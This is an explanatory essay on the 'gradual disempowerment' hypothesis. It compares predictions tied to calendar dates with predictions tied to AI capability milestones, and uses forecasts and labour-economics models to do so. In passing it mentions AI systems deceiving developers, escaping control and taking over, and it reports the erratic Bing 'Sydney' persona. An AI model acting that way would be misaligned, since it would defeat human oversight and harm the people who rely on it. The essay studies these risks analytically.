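# Predicting human disempowerment by AI: dates versus capability milestones

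## What gradual disempowerment claims, and two ways to date it

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state because artificial intelligence (AI) replaces the human work those systems depend on. Companies, governments and individuals would hand over tasks one at a time, for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed, until people had little say in how their societies run. No AI system would need to seize power. The idea belongs to the study of existential risk from AI, the risk that AI leads to human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most earlier work in that field dealt with sudden events, such as an AI system deceiving its developers and escaping their control.

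Six researchers set out the gradual disempowerment hypothesis under that name in January 2025, and a version of their paper appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. Some people who find the hypothesis plausible predict disempowerment by a particular year or within a range of years. Others predict that it will come once AI does most of the thinking work that people now do, without saying when that will be. Ten uneventful years would count against a dated prediction but might count little or not at all against a conditional one. This is convenient for proponents of the conditional prediction, so it is worth asking whether the condition is fair.

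### The argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, the ICML version of their paper, that large social systems serve people partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The rest of that control is implicit. An economy needs workers, a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create and pass on its stories. Institutions with these needs have to keep people alive, reasonably capable and at least somewhat cooperative, even where nobody in charge cares about their welfare.

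If AI can do the work more cheaply, the need for human workers goes away, and people's explicit control weakens too. A person without a wage has less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what that person wants. A government that draws its revenue from automated firms, and whose police and army are mostly machines, risks less by ignoring an election.

In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*, Jan Kulveit supports the political case with a comparison to oil states. He says states need citizens to pay taxes and fight in armies. Oil states tend to be authoritarian because they don't rely on most of their citizens for taxes, and a state with an AI-run economy and army might go the same way. The comparison supports little more than a tendency, since Norway has a great deal of oil and is a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and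 still needs its people as workers and soldiers, so it only partly tests what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens.

Gradual disempowerment does not require bad intentions. CBS News illustrates the competitive pressure with an imaginary hammer manufacturer whose boss knows the workers' families and does not want to fire anyone. A competitor buys robots and AI agents that make hammers faster and more cheaply. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the boss either replaces the staff or goes out of business. Armies face similar pressure, since a force that waits for human decisions will be slower than an enemy that does not.

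Kulveit and colleagues see an existential risk, not only a risk of unemployment, because they argue that losses of human influence in one domain feed losses in the others. Economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change affects what people buy and how they vote. They also expect that where a system already departs from what people want, AI can push it further in that direction. They argue that the result could be effectively irreversible, and they count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

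"Gradual Disempowerment" is an ICML position paper, a category for arguments rather than experimental results, and it describes what could happen. Its argument depends heavily on the inference that institutions that no longer need people will no longer serve them. Someone can accept that AI will make human labour unnecessary and still expect property rights, constitutions and habit to keep people in charge for a long time.

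How bad the outcome would be depends on what people lose. In relative disempowerment, their share of influence shrinks while their standard of living holds steady or even rises. For example, a household in 2045 might have twice its present income, in an economy where AI-run firms trade mostly with each other and human customers account for five per cent of spending. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need, for instance because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy. The paper draws this distinction in its discussion of the economy. It matters for testing predictions because statistics on income, hunger and life expectancy would show an absolute loss but could look excellent throughout a relative one.

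### Predictions by date and predictions by capability

A calendar-indexed prediction is a prediction that something will happen by a stated date. An example is "By the end of 2040, people will have lost effective control of most national economies." A capability-indexed prediction is a prediction that something will happen within a stated time after AI reaches a stated level, called the milestone, whenever that is. An example is "Within fifteen years after AI first does most cognitive work, people will have lost effective control of most national economies." A milestone can concern what AI is able to do, how widely people use it, or how much human work it has replaced, and these could be years apart.

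Forecasts tend to mix the two. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), David Krueger, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years, unless there is a course correction. He thinks that complete disempowerment and extinction, whether sudden or gradual, could be more likely than not as a result, but he gives no date for the disempowerment.

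Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, does put a date on it, and Kulveit and colleagues quote the forecast in their review of related work. Andrew Critch works on AI risk at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founded a healthcare company. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever intellectual work people can do) in 2025 with a probability of 20%, and before the end of 2029 with a probability of 80%. His numbers for what follows were:

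- a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and dies out as a result;
- a further 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AGI after its arrival, in a way that ends in extinction through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all of these.

He placed 40 of those further 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

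He expects disempowerment to come through an economy that can run without people. Mining, construction, manufacturing and freight all help to build and maintain machines, so he expects them to thrive while industries that serve only humans, such as healthcare and agriculture, decline. He thinks 1–10% of people would knowingly tolerate this and gain power from it along the way. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, from which he estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay with human extinction. This informal sample from one profession is weak evidence for a claim about who will steer the world economy.

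Critch's event is also narrower than gradual disempowerment because it requires everyone to die, which excludes a world where people live on comfortably without influence. His probability for gradual disempowerment in the broad sense should therefore be at least 50%.

This forecast gives a range of years, but it also depends on a capability milestone, since it predicts that people will cede control *after* AGI arrives. The range starts in 2030 because Critch expects AGI by about then. If AGI arrives in 2045 instead, the 2030s will pass without the handover and the dated forecast will fail, but that failure won't show whether AGI leads people to hand over the economy.

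Critch's numbers give a rough estimate of the social claim on its own. In comment replies on the LessWrong copy of his post, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he confirms that the 35% and the 50% do not overlap and add up to 85%. Humanity therefore has a 65% chance of getting past the early loss of control, and the gradual handover accounts for 50 of those 65 percentage points. This puts the chance of a gradual handover at about 77% if people survive the first danger, or somewhat higher if some of the 65 points belong to futures in which AGI never comes. The 77% reflects his theory of society much more closely than the 40% for the 2030s does.

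The replies also show that the date would be hard to check. Critch means the time at which extinction becomes inevitable, which could come well before everyone has died, so a person alive in 2041 might have no way to tell whether that point had passed. One commenter objected that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold the large majority of economic and political power, so the harder task would be to agree that the danger is real. That is an objection to the 77%, and it would apply equally if AGI were fifty years away.

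### How the two forms connect

Let *M* be the year in which AI reaches the milestone and *L* the year in which people lose their influence. The chance of loss by some year *T* is then a sum over the possible milestone dates:

$$P(L \le T) = \sum_{t \le T} P(M = t) \times P(L \le T \mid M = t)$$

For each year in which the milestone might arrive, the formula multiplies the chance that it arrives that year by the chance that, if it does, loss follows by *T*. It then adds up the results. The first factor comes from a forecast about AI and the second from a theory about society. The formula leaves out any loss that happens without the milestone, so someone who thinks that influence already erodes in step with AI adoption would add the chance that the milestone has not arrived by *T* multiplied by the chance of loss by *T* in that case.

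In a hypothetical case, Ana and Ben agree about society but disagree about when AI will do most cognitive work. Both think that people will not lose their influence before that milestone, and that the chance they lose it is 40% within ten years after it and 70% within twenty. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the milestone can arrive only in 2030, in 2040 or at some time after 2050.

| Milestone arrives | Chance of loss by 2050 in that case (Ana and Ben) | Ana's chance for this date | Ben's chance for this date |
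|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 70% | 60% | 10% |
| 2040 | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| After 2050 | 0% | 10% | 70% |

Ana puts the chance of loss by 2050 at 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, and Ben puts it at 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.15. Someone who heard only these two figures would think Ana believes in gradual disempowerment and Ben doubts it, although they hold the same theory.

Suppose that people still have their influence in 2050. If the milestone has not arrived, Ana's AI forecast looks poor, since she gave this a 10% chance, but this is no evidence for or against the theory she shares with Ben. If the milestone arrived in 2030, Ana and Ben have the same reason to doubt the theory, because under the theory there was only a 30% chance of twenty years without loss.

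People who disagree can also give the same probability for a date. Cleo is certain the milestone will arrive in 2030 but thinks loss within twenty years of it has only a 15% chance. So her figure for 2050 is 15%, the same as Ben's, although she disagrees with him about nearly everything else.

Some real forecasters hold a position similar to Cleo's. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in 2023, half worried about AI and half sceptical. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The researchers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines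 the future. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

So most of that 405-year gap seems to lie in the second factor of the formula, the time between powerful AI and its consequences. This inference is only approximate, because two people who agree on "by 2100" can still differ by decades on the date, and a participant could have regarded the displacement of humans as a good thing. Some sceptics also argued that physical abilities matter, not just cognitive ones, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. On that view, AI that passes the 95% mark has not yet reached the level that matters, and part of the disagreement is about which milestone to use.

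A real case is a bit like Ana and Ben's. *AI 2027* describes a scenario of very fast AI progress, while *AI as Normal Technology* expects slow and ordinary change. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* reports that the two sides still disagree about how radical AI's effects will be, but agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. This agreement covers only what happens before the milestone, which is part of what Ana and Ben share, but a comparison of dates would hide it.

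Some forecasters publish the two factors separately, which allows a rough calculation. *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives a 50% chance that it arrives by 2034. The post also gives a 50% chance that fewer than ten years will separate AGI from a "point of no return", when humans could not plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them, perhaps because AI controls too much of the economy and government. This definition covers sudden takeovers as well as gradual ones. If the date and the delay are independent, the chance of passing that point by the end of 2044 is at least 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. This is a minimum because it leaves out cases such as AGI in 2028 followed by a twelve-year delay.

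Independence is doubtful, though, because Alexander thinks AI that speeds up AI research would both bring AGI sooner and shorten the time from AGI to superintelligence. If early arrival and a short delay go together, his beliefs imply a figure higher than 25%. The second factor in the formula therefore has to depend on the milestone date *t*, since the delay after AGI in 2028 may differ from the delay after AGI in 2060. Alexander calls his number for the point of no return hand-wavy.

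### What each form is good for

If a prediction has a date, everyone knows when to check it. People also need dates to decide what to do. Critch went into healthcare partly because he expected AI to threaten that industry's existence in the 2030s. Krueger wants an immediate international ban on developing more powerful AI, which would be less urgent if he expected superhuman AI in 2100.

If the date passes without disempowerment, the missed forecast alone does not show why. AI may have progressed more slowly than the forecaster expected, the theory about society may be false, or people may have taken the warning seriously and prevented the outcome. Critch asks readers to do the last of these and to treat his 85% as something they can change.

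A capability-indexed prediction doesn't depend on when AI arrives. If AI does most cognitive work and people keep their influence throughout the stated period, either the social theory has failed or somebody intervened, and proponents can no longer blame slow AI progress. The drawback is that nobody can score the prediction until the milestone has been reached and the period has ended. If the milestone is never reached, the prediction is void and counts as neither right nor wrong, so a proponent could hold it for a lifetime without risk of being proved wrong. A vague milestone makes this worse because people can dispute whether it has been reached. Critch's forecast doesn't define AGI, so in 2040 its defenders and critics could still be arguing about whether the period had begun.

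## When proponents say disempowerment begins

Anyone who predicts that people will lose influence after AI reaches a milestone needs a reason to expect little loss before it. Proponents of gradual disempowerment have not agreed on when the losses begin, and parts of the same text can support different readings. On the incremental reading, human influence has already begun to decline, roughly in step with AI adoption. On the threshold reading, decisive losses begin only once AI does most cognitive work. Only the threshold reading makes that milestone a natural condition for a prediction. Someone who holds the incremental reading should be willing to predict some loss in the next few years.

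### One paper, two readings

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., January 2025 version) says that the feedback that protects people will start to break down "once AI has begun to displace humans". It also argues that people become less able to steer social systems as those systems come to rely less on human labour and thinking. Both claims imply that a little displacement brings a little disempowerment. The paper includes examples of pressures that already exist: AI companies resist regulation that would cut their profits, states compete over AI research, and some people try to reduce the stigma against romantic relationships with AI. These examples show that people have motives to give AI a larger role, but not that anyone has lost influence yet.

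Kulveit and colleagues describe an effect that could come before any automation, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. Once a task looks like a candidate for automation, firms have less reason to train people for it and individuals have less reason to learn it, so the money goes into AI instead. The lack of skilled people then makes automation more likely. If hospitals expect AI to read medical scans by 2035 and cut radiology training in 2028, they may have too few radiologists by 2035 to change course, even if the AI is worse than they had hoped. In the meantime, though, the remaining radiologists could be scarce enough to demand higher pay, so the first visible effect might be that some workers gain bargaining power.

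In other passages, disempowerment depends on people becoming unnecessary. If institutions serve people because they need them, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, even a totalitarian state has some reason to look after the people in its security forces. A state that now needs half as many workers still has to keep those workers fed, trained and fairly cooperative, so this protection could last through most of the transition to full automation. In the paper's simplified picture of the labour market, wages likewise rise at first and collapse only later.

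The word "incremental" in the paper's subtitle describes AI development. AI could improve in small steps while people lose most of their influence late and quickly. To see how, let *s* be the substitution share, which is the share of cognitive work, weighted by its wage value, that AI does in place of people. Suppose that

$$\text{share of influence lost} = s^n$$

With *n* = 1, people lose influence in proportion to substitution, as on the incremental reading. With *n* = 10, they have lost only 0.1% of their influence when AI does half the work, 35% when it does 90%, and 90% when it does 99%. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured *n* and influence has no agreed unit. Still, someone can accept that every bit of displacement reduces human influence and expect decades in which little seems to happen. Kulveit and colleagues leave the shape of the curve open, listing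 the tipping points beyond which human influence is in serious trouble as a question for future research.

### Duvenaud's sequence

In an interview published in January 2026, David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of the paper "Gradual Disempowerment", told the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that he thinks gradual disempowerment is happening "in a few small ways already". He expects it to continue until machines do much of the military's work or people have a much weaker connection to state institutions. He thinks a faster loss of power will probably follow, such as a coup or a new kind of cartel-like government.

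The military matters in this sequence because soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup. Today someone who wants to seize power has to persuade commanders and troops, and citizens can phone soldiers they know to find out who is in charge. If a few people hold the administrator rights to a robot army, neither check works. In a country where soldiers and police make up 1% of the workforce, a government could automate nearly all of their jobs while AI did only a small part of the economy's cognitive work. But a robot army needs capable robots and factories to build them, so it could equally well come after AI takes over most office work.

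Duvenaud's view of how much the early losses matter is close to the threshold reading. He says he wouldn't be very scared of a machine government as long as humans were still indispensable in some important roles, because "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He would be much more scared of a human government that didn't need him at all.

Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is one in which the world is partway through gradual disempowerment when it either fails to align its AI systems or suffers some other, much faster takeover. This makes predictions harder to score, because gradual disempowerment is supposed to happen without a sudden takeover. If a general with a robot army seized power in 2041, after fifteen years in which citizens had lost touch with their government, a judge would have to decide whether the gradual part had been enough to count. Anyone who bases a prediction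 on Duvenaud's sequence should decide in advance how to score such a case.

In Duvenaud's account, material hardship comes much later, if it comes at all. He expects goods and services to become far cheaper at first, and he thinks there could be a long period when people live comfortably but have little influence. The frightening phase comes once the machine economy has doubled often enough for land or energy to run short, although he thinks people might lose the competition for political power well before then. He gives no growth rate, and the timing depends on it. Growing to a thousand times the size of today's economy, for example, takes about ten doublings, which would take ten years if the economy doubled every year and two hundred if it doubled every twenty.

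Duvenaud puts his probability of doom by 2100 at 70–80%. By doom he means a world that has lost almost everything he values, even if people are still alive in some form. The host, Rob Wiblin, had asked how that probability divides between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave a single figure for both. Because the figure also isn't tied to a milestone, it doesn't show when he expects the gradual process to do serious damage.

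Duvenaud also told 80,000 Hours that disempowerment could be hard to recognise until the day it is complete. He compares people to a turkey that takes each meal as a sign of the farmer's goodwill while being fattened for slaughter. He says good empowerment can look a lot like bad disempowerment, and that politicians who rely on AI advice may well represent their voters better in the short run. If so, he doesn't need to point to large losses today, but it is also harder for him to support his claim that small losses have already begun, since an observer could mistake them for gains.

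### Thresholds in society

Some proponents tie the critical point to society's ability to cope. In their review of related work, Kulveit and colleagues quote Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, which she illustrates with a frog in slowly heating water. On her account, harms from AI build up and weaken society until a triggering event leads to irreversible collapse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario as manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and violations of rights.

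None of these requires AI to do most cognitive work. In Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, damage therefore starts early, but collapse comes suddenly, at a point that depends on how much damage a society can absorb. Two countries with identical AI systems could reach that point decades apart, and a milestone based only on AI capability would not reflect the difference.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, puts a threshold of this kind into a mathematical model. Policy myopia is the tendency of governments to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, larger dangers. Sahoo argues that AI systems that compete for attention would make this worse. Governments would rush from crisis to crisis, human deliberation would look too slow, and officials would leave more decisions to AI. People would then get less practice at judging and challenging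 those decisions. In slightly simplified notation, human decision-making capacity *C* changes from one year to the next as follows:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \times (1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t)$$

Here *D* is the share of decisions about resources that AI makes without human deliberation, and *U* is 1 in a year when people leave their capacity unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09, based on studies of outsourcing and of how skills fade. If institutions delegated everything and left their capacity unused, they would lose 17% of their remaining capacity each year and have about 6% of the original left after fifteen years. Sahoo argues that below some critical level, rebuilding the capacity would cost more than any institution would be willing to pay.

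The model reaches that level in 15–20 years with these values, in 8–12 years with faster decay, and in 40–50 years with slower decay. These periods begin when AI systems at or beyond the level of AGI start to allocate resources, so the prediction is still indexed to capability, although the threshold lies in human institutions. If such systems arrived in 2030, the middle estimate would put the point of no return between 2045 and 2050.

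The numbers deserve little weight, however. As written, the equation has no term for rebuilding capacity, so any lasting delegation drives *C* towards zero. Sahoo's result that standard safeguards only delay the threshold follows largely from this omission. The paper is also inconsistent about when the threshold arrives with safeguards, giving 25–35 years in the main text and 25 years, give or take four, in a chart.

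Sahoo's historical evidence is that US federal spending on prevention reportedly fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Sahoo equates this with a fall from about 86% of federal spending to about 52%, which cannot be right, because the US government spent more than $2.5 trillion in 2007. Even correct figures would mostly show that governments can neglect prevention without AI.

The 2025 essay "The Intelligence Curse", by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is closer to the threshold reading. Wiblin, in his summary for 80,000 Hours, describes it as being about how people can keep economic or political influence when they no longer do useful work. Duvenaud advises a related company, Workshop Labs, which plans to train AI assistants on individual workers' knowledge so that the workers earn the income from their own automation. He thinks this could preserve the value of their knowledge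 for a bit longer, but he expects it to fall to zero in the long run. If he is right, this approach could only delay the threshold.

### Which effects could come early

Most of the economic losses depend on AI replacing a great deal of human work. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour receives about 60% of US GDP and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. As long as most households live on wages and spend them, most companies have to sell things that people want. An economy that mainly served machines would require AI systems to control a large share of spending, which goes far beyond helping with office work.

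Some economic effects could come sooner. Firms can let AI choose whom to hire and where to invest while they still employ thousands of people, and shoppers can follow AI recommendations while they still earn a wage. Workers in a single occupation can also lose bargaining power as soon as AI does their work well enough. Illustrators, for example, might no longer be able to put pressure on employers by striking, even if plumbers still could. These early losses would be limited to particular occupations and could easily go unnoticed in national statistics.

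Culture is the best candidate for early effects, because spending time with AI can influence what people think even if they keep their jobs. AI-made stories and pictures can spread because they are cheap to make and personalized, even where the best human artists are still better. AI companions offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get from others. As more conversation passes through AI, people who avoid it may find it harder to take part.

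One small early example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 displayed an erratic personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became part of the training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies easily fall into similar behaviour, but they consider the actual harm small. Duvenaud's example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model to which many users had become attached. OpenAI tried to retire it when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but reversed the decision after an outcry. Duvenaud agrees that this was not disempowerment in itself, since people wanted the model and got it. Both cases show that AI can affect culture before it replaces most workers, though people could still change the result in each.

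Tom Davidson, a researcher who has studied how AI could help small groups seize power, gives a reason to expect the serious cultural losses later. As Wiblin told 80,000 Hours listeners, Davidson argues that people may stop producing most culture but will remain its main buyers as long as they have most of the money, so AI would write books and make films to suit human tastes. Duvenaud replies that culture for humans could end up as a small niche beside a much larger machine economy. That may eventually be true, but Duvenaud is describing a world where people have already lost most of their economic power, so his reply doesn't refute Davidson's point about the earlier years.

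A stronger reply to Davidson is that people often buy things they later regret. Wiblin and Duvenaud discuss clickbait and addictive drugs, which sell well even though many users wish they used less. Kulveit and colleagues warn that even AI that only tried to appeal to humans could speed up cultural change and find psychological weaknesses faster than people learn to resist. Human spending power protects people much less against culture that exploits them than against culture that ignores them. Duvenaud adds that there will be strong pressure to change people's minds through culture while they still have votes or vetoes that matter, which would make cultural influence most important before they lose political power.

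In politics, disempowerment could begin with politicians relying on AI to decide which laws to pass and how to word them. Lawyers already use AI to draft contracts. Politicians would keep their formal powers, and a determined minister could still ignore the AI's advice. Governments could stop depending on working citizens for tax revenue only much later, once AI-run firms supply most of it.

Duvenaud expects trouble somewhere in between. If perhaps 30–40% of people had no work, he argues, they would have time to protest constantly, and a government that tolerated this would collapse. The government would therefore restrict their freedoms, and it would no longer need their work enough to hold back. Wiblin doubts that the pressure on governments would be strong enough to overcome people's interest in defending their rights, especially while people still had substantial wealth. He also doubts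 that Britain would immediately become autocratic even if AI replaced all its workers very quickly. Duvenaud agrees that support for democracy would more likely fade over time, so political losses could come well after the milestone.

The table uses AI doing most cognitive work as the milestone.

| Area | Before the milestone, incremental reading | Before the milestone, threshold reading | After the milestone, both readings |
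|---|---|---|---|
| Work and income | Workers lose bargaining power in one occupation after another, and firms train fewer people | Jobs change, but wages and household spending still steer the economy | Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and companies depend less on human customers |
| Culture | AI companions, content and advice increasingly decide what people want | People use AI heavily, but their money and attention still decide what spreads | AI systems make much of the culture, and some of it needs no human audience |
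| State | Officials follow AI advice they can't check, and voters have less effect on policy | Officials use AI but still need taxpayers, staff and soldiers | Governments can fund and defend themselves without most of their citizens |
| Living standards | Could rise | Could rise | Could rise for a long time, then fall if land or energy becomes scarce |

Heavy AI use before the milestone fits both readings, so counting AI companions or AI-written laws can't show which is right. A more useful test would be whether people can still change a result they dislike, for instance by voting out a government or refusing to buy a product. Another difference is that after the milestone, people keep losing influence at much the same pace on the incremental reading, but start to lose it much faster on the threshold reading.

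### Resistance before the milestone

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks accounts like these leave out people's resistance. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes the losses worse but none that would slow them. In his view, they treat people as onlookers while society slides towards catastrophe. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which labourers destroyed threshing machines. More recently, the Writers Guild of America contested the use of AI in film and television in 2023 and demanded protective rules. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

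The conflict could start well before AI does most cognitive work, because people respond to what they believe is happening. A company might blame AI for layoffs caused by bad management. Jedlička argues that the true cause matters less politically than who the public blames. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when reactions to the expected arrival of very powerful AI become strong enough to redirect its development, its use or the rules around it. This could happen before the predicted technology arrives, and might even prevent it from arriving.

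The objection is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, protests and revolution, but mainly to explain how AI would weaken them. They also propose remedies, such as taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight, which assume that people can still act. Duvenaud gives conflict a larger role, since in his account unrest provokes governments to take away political freedom. He allows that leaders might see the danger and coordinate in time, but fears that an early disaster would divide people as COVID did, with half demanding more control and half less. So resistance might stop disempowerment or speed it up. The history doesn't clearly support Jedlička either, and he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

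The timing of resistance also affects whether it succeeds. A strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. If the incremental reading is right, people will notice losses while they still have leverage, and Jedlička's negative feedback has a good chance of working. If the threshold reading is right, people will have leverage for years but few losses to protest, and by the time the losses are obvious, a strike will do employers little harm. People could still resist in time, but only by acting on a forecast. Jedlička thinks they might, since in his account expectations alone can mobilise them.

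Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would spread as uniformly across countries as the gradual accounts suggest. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI, and the United States has relied more on voluntary rules. If he is right, a prediction about most national economies needs a separate milestone date for each country, because a date ten years after the milestone in the United States might be only two years after it in France.

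Jedlička accepts that the social processes leading to resistance could take years or decades, and that events could follow the gradual disempowerment story for a long time before unrest or revolution suddenly interrupted it. A long calm would therefore fit both his account and the threshold reading, although he expects it to end in an uprising rather than a rapid loss of human influence.

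## Why human influence might hold until most cognitive work is automated

On the threshold reading, AI could take over a large part of human work while people stay about as hard to replace as before. The usual explanation is that tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the others. Suppose AI can design a house and fill in the permit forms in a minute. Builders still need months to build it, so the number of new houses depends on the number of builders. Cheaper design work increases the demand for builders and raises their pay. Human labour loses this advantage only when machines can do nearly all of the steps, because until then some step that needs people limits how much gets done.

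Kulveit and colleagues draw the same pattern in their graph of the labour market, where wages collapse before AI has taken over every task. The graph simplifies simulations that Korinek and Suh ran in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) and contains no data, so the case for a late collapse depends on whether real economies resemble their model.

### A model with a bottleneck

The economists Korinek and Suh model work as a set of very small tasks. Machines can do every task below some level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. The results then depend largely on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily one task can replace another. If the price of one task halves relative to the others, an elasticity of 0.5 means the economy uses about 41% more of that task and spends about 29% less on it. With an elasticity of 2, it uses four times as much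 and spends twice as much. So when the elasticity is below 1, a task that AI makes cheap earns a smaller share of income, and a larger share goes to whatever is still scarce.

Let *b* be the share of tasks that machines do, *K* the amount of AI capital (computers, software and robots) and *L* the amount of human labour. Machines spread evenly over their tasks, so each of those gets *K*/*b*. People spread over the rest, which get *L*/(1 − *b*) each. With an elasticity of 0.5, Korinek and Suh's equation for output becomes

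$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{b^2}{K} + \dfrac{(1-b)^2}{L}}$$

and the share of income that goes to workers is

$$\text{labour's share} = \frac{(1-b)^2/L}{\dfrac{b^2}{K} + \dfrac{(1-b)^2}{L}}$$

The wage is labour's share multiplied by output and divided by *L*.

With *K* = 100, *L* = 1 and half of the tasks automated, machines do 200 units of each of their tasks and people do 2 units of each of theirs. Output is just under 4, for the same reason that someone who drives half of a route at 200 km/h and the other half at 2 km/h averages just under 4 km/h. Doubling *K* would barely raise output.

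The table uses the same *K* and *L* throughout and compares an elasticity of 0.5 with an elasticity of 2.

| Share of tasks automated | Labour's share (elasticity 0.5) | Wage (elasticity 0.5) | Labour's share (elasticity 2) | Wage (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | almost 100% | 1.2 | 23% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 99% | 3.9 | 9% | 5.5 |
| 90% | 55% | 31 | 3% | 3.1 |
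| 95% | 22% | 19 | 2% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, workers still receive 99% of income when machines do half of the tasks, and their wage has almost quadrupled. The wage peaks when machines do about 90% of the tasks, then falls almost back to its starting level over the next nine percentage points. Just above 99%, the formulas stop applying because so few tasks still need people that some workers go back to tasks that machines can also do. From then on, an hour of human work earns as much as the same work done by a machine.

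With an elasticity of 2, labour's share has dropped to 23% by the time machines do a tenth of the tasks. In between, with an elasticity of 1, labour's share is 1 − *b*, so it falls by one percentage point for each percentage point of tasks automated. This is the closest match to the incremental reading. The same model can therefore produce either reading, depending on the elasticity.

Labour's share of income distinguishes an economy with an elasticity of 0.5 from one with an elasticity of 2. If AI does half of the tasks and workers still receive nearly all of the income, the elasticity could be 0.5 but not 2. Rising wages would not distinguish the two, because at the halfway point wages have risen in both cases, and by more with the elasticity of 2.

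All tasks in the model start out equally valuable, so *b* matches the substitution share if we weight each task by what it paid before automation. If we use current pay instead, then when half the tasks are automated, they bring in only 1% of income, and someone could reasonably say that AI has hardly replaced anyone.

### Automation races against investment

The table holds AI capital fixed at 100 and starts from a world without any machines, so its numbers are only illustrative. Korinek and Suh's simulations start from conditions less favourable to workers, with machines of all kinds already doing 61% of tasks and 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. Workers there receive 66% of income, which is close to the real figure.

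Suppose AI takes over half of the work that people still do in this economy. If capital stays at 4.6 units, Korinek and Suh's equations imply that labour's share falls to 21% and wages fall by 57%, even with an elasticity of 0.5. If capital grows by about 80%, wages hold steady, though labour's share still drops to 33%. Capital grows that much in ten years at 6% a year. If AI takes over the same work in five years, capital has to grow by about 12% a year to keep wages steady.

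So a late threshold requires plenty of machines as well as a low elasticity. When machines are scarce, automation spreads them thinly across tasks, and they never become abundant enough to make the remaining human work very valuable. AI might bring that abundance, since copying software costs very little, but chips, power stations and robots take time to build. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek describes a race between automation, which lowers wages, and new capital, which raises them. He notes that people can lose this race "even if full automation is never reached."

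Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race:

- In the business-as-usual version, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise roughly in line with it, indefinitely.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are over.
- If machines can do everything within five years, the collapse comes after about three.
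- If a burst of automation leaves behind a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse early but start to recover around year nine, once there is enough capital to make human labour scarce again.

The recovery in the last version matters because disempowerment is supposed to be permanent. Losing bargaining power for several years would be terrible for workers, but people would get their economic leverage back. Whether they could still use it would depend on what governments and companies had done in the meantime.

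If some tasks always remain for people, the future of wages depends on the speed of automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages eventually collapse only if machines keep taking over more than 18% of the remaining human tasks every year. Below that rate, wages grow forever. But if machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse no matter how much people save and invest.

The model's results also change when land or minerals limit production. If these fixed resources earn 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and human labour stops being scarce after about 25 years. This seems too gloomy as a forecast, since wages rose over the past century despite limited land and steady automation. The mismatch is probably because the calculation leaves out general technological progress, which raises the returns to both labour and capital. Korinek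 and Suh add such progress in a separate extension. Still, a strong bottleneck doesn't guarantee a late threshold if machines and people compete for the same land and energy.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

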